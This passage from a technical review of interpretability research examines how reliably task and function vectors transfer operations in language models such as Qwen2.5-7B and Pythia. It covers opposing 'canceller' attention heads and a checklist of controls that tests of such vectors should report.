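A researcher who tries many layers, tasks and wordings will probably find some transfer by luck. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried to prevent this by fixing the candidates, controls and pass criteria before looking at the confirmation data. The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sets of 16 symbols (the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit strings of zeros and ones). The operations were next, previous and mirror image, and each list wrapped around from its last symbol to its first.

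For each symbol $x$, Shan subtracted the activation for one operation from the activation for another:

$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{previous}}(x) - h_{\text{next}}(x)$$

The difference was then inserted into a prompt about another set of symbols, five places further along. For instance, the difference computed for the integer 3 was inserted into a prompt that asked for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change of operation, the answer should move from "j" to "h". The offset prevents a copied answer from passing, because the integers 4 and 2 correspond to "e" and "c".

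Each of the 36 candidates was a combination of wording, symbol sets and operations. Five passed the first round and three passed the confirmation round, but only one passed both, the example above of the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters.

A pass rate of 1 in 36 makes transfer look rarer than the evidence supports. Shan tested a candidate only if the model could do the tasks nearly perfectly without intervention. Twelve candidates qualified in the first round and six in the second. The rest went untested but still counted as failures because the model couldn't do the tasks reliably.

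For the successful candidate, adding the difference between the two operations' vectors produced 55% of the change seen when asking for the other operation. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3%, so nearly all of the effect depends on direction. But differences between the wrong pair of operations still produced 29%, so about half of the effect is not specific to the operation. With only random controls, almost all of it would have seemed specific.

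Shan computed a new difference for every symbol, whereas a task vector has to work for all inputs. This makes the test easier, so the one success doesn't show that the model has a single vector for "previous". It is better evidence that some information about the operation can transfer between letters and integers, at least in this model at layers 20 and 21.

### Heads that push against the right answer

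A function vector is a sum of attention head outputs, so it can also misrepresent the task if some of those heads work against it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* looked for such heads in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to label pairs of numbers as A or B after seeing four examples. In one prompt, (3, 5) and (4, 5) are labeled A, while (1, 2) and (2, 3) are labeled B. If the rule is that A means a sum above 7, the answer for (6, 3) is A.

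The study selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depends on the labels in the examples, then changed the rule and measured whether each head moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. It calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing ones cancellers. Across six combinations of model and task, covering two families of rules, it counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted on both tasks.

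In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed it by 0.00. Testing only the removal of the whole group would therefore have wrongly suggested that these heads have no effect.

Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. These gains are limited evidence because the models started at only 55–61% on a task with two possible answers. When the study replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of removing them, accuracy on the second family of rules rose even without the writers' specific contributions. The changes in log-probability are more convincing because they went in the expected direction in every combination with both methods.

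It isn't clear how many cancellers end up in function vectors. Todd and colleagues' ranking should put a head near the bottom if it consistently lowers the right answer's probability. But the ranking averages over tasks, and a head's role can change between tasks. In the smallest model, removing the group of cancellers found on the first family of rules lowered the score of the correct antonym by 1.56, so these heads support the right answer on antonyms. A head could therefore be included in a fixed set because it helps with antonyms, but weaken the vector for some other task.

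Ranking heads by size carries a more direct risk because it ignores the sign. The study listed the 20 heads in each model with the largest effects in either direction. For the first family of rules, the lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the second family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. The deviation ranking of Adler and colleagues also ignores the sign, but it is based on a head's output instead of its effect on the answer, so the proportions may differ. Opposing heads might still explain some of the large differences between tasks in their results.

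Suppose three heads contribute 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 to the right answer's score, for a total of 0.7. Leaving out the last head would raise the total to 1.1. It is an open question whether real function vectors would improve in the same way, because a head that lowers the answer's score in a full prompt may have a different effect when its average output is inserted into another prompt at a different layer.

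Opposing heads can also be useful. Gao and Gao found about two dozen that write against whichever label appeared last, in models including Llama-3.2-3B. Removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label but left it biased towards the most recent one. Averaging over prompts with different last labels should mostly cancel these heads' contributions. A vector from a single prompt would keep them, which may be one reason single-prompt vectors are noisier.

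### What a test of a task vector should report

Each item below would have exposed a specific failure:

| What to report | Failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| The number of distinct inputs and outputs in the demonstrations | Month vectors went wrong when prompts contained only three to five distinct months |
| Accuracy on each task before averaging | An average of 26% hid the shifts on which the vectors almost never worked |
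| A margin against the most likely wrong task, on queries where the two tasks have different answers | The vectors made the model name a neighbouring month |
| Cosines between different tasks as well as between repeats of one task | Month vectors repeated almost perfectly because most of their content was common to all shifts |
| The effect of another task's vector at the same length | In Qwen, another task's vector worked as well as the past-tense vector |
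| The vector's length compared with the natural change in activation | Vectors 26 and 77 times too long worked, but had almost no effect at natural length |
| The effect of activations from prompts with the same computation or the same answer | Qwen's apparent transfer of time addition was no larger than the control |
| What the receiving prompt already specifies | The same vector reached 80% in an open prompt and 0% against an explicit request |
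| Whether each head helps or hurts on the task being tested | Writers and cancellers added up to no effect |

Pass thresholds should also be based on real vectors. In the month experiment, the researchers set thresholds once with random data and once by shuffling the labels of the real vectors. The thresholds from random data were about 150 times too low in two tests and 100 times too high in another, probably because random data lack the large component that the real vectors share.

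Nadaf notes that mean accuracy can rise even when individual examples get worse, so it would also help to report per-query results, including how many right answers became wrong.

The researchers could compute the number of distinct months, the accuracy for each shift and the margin from prompts and outputs they already had, without running the model again. The margin works only if someone suspects the right alternative, but the distributional measure from Kwon and colleagues doesn't require this. With demonstrations of a shift by 5, the model favours July for February, and with the faulty vector it favours January or March, so the divergence would be large even if nobody had thought of neighbouring months.
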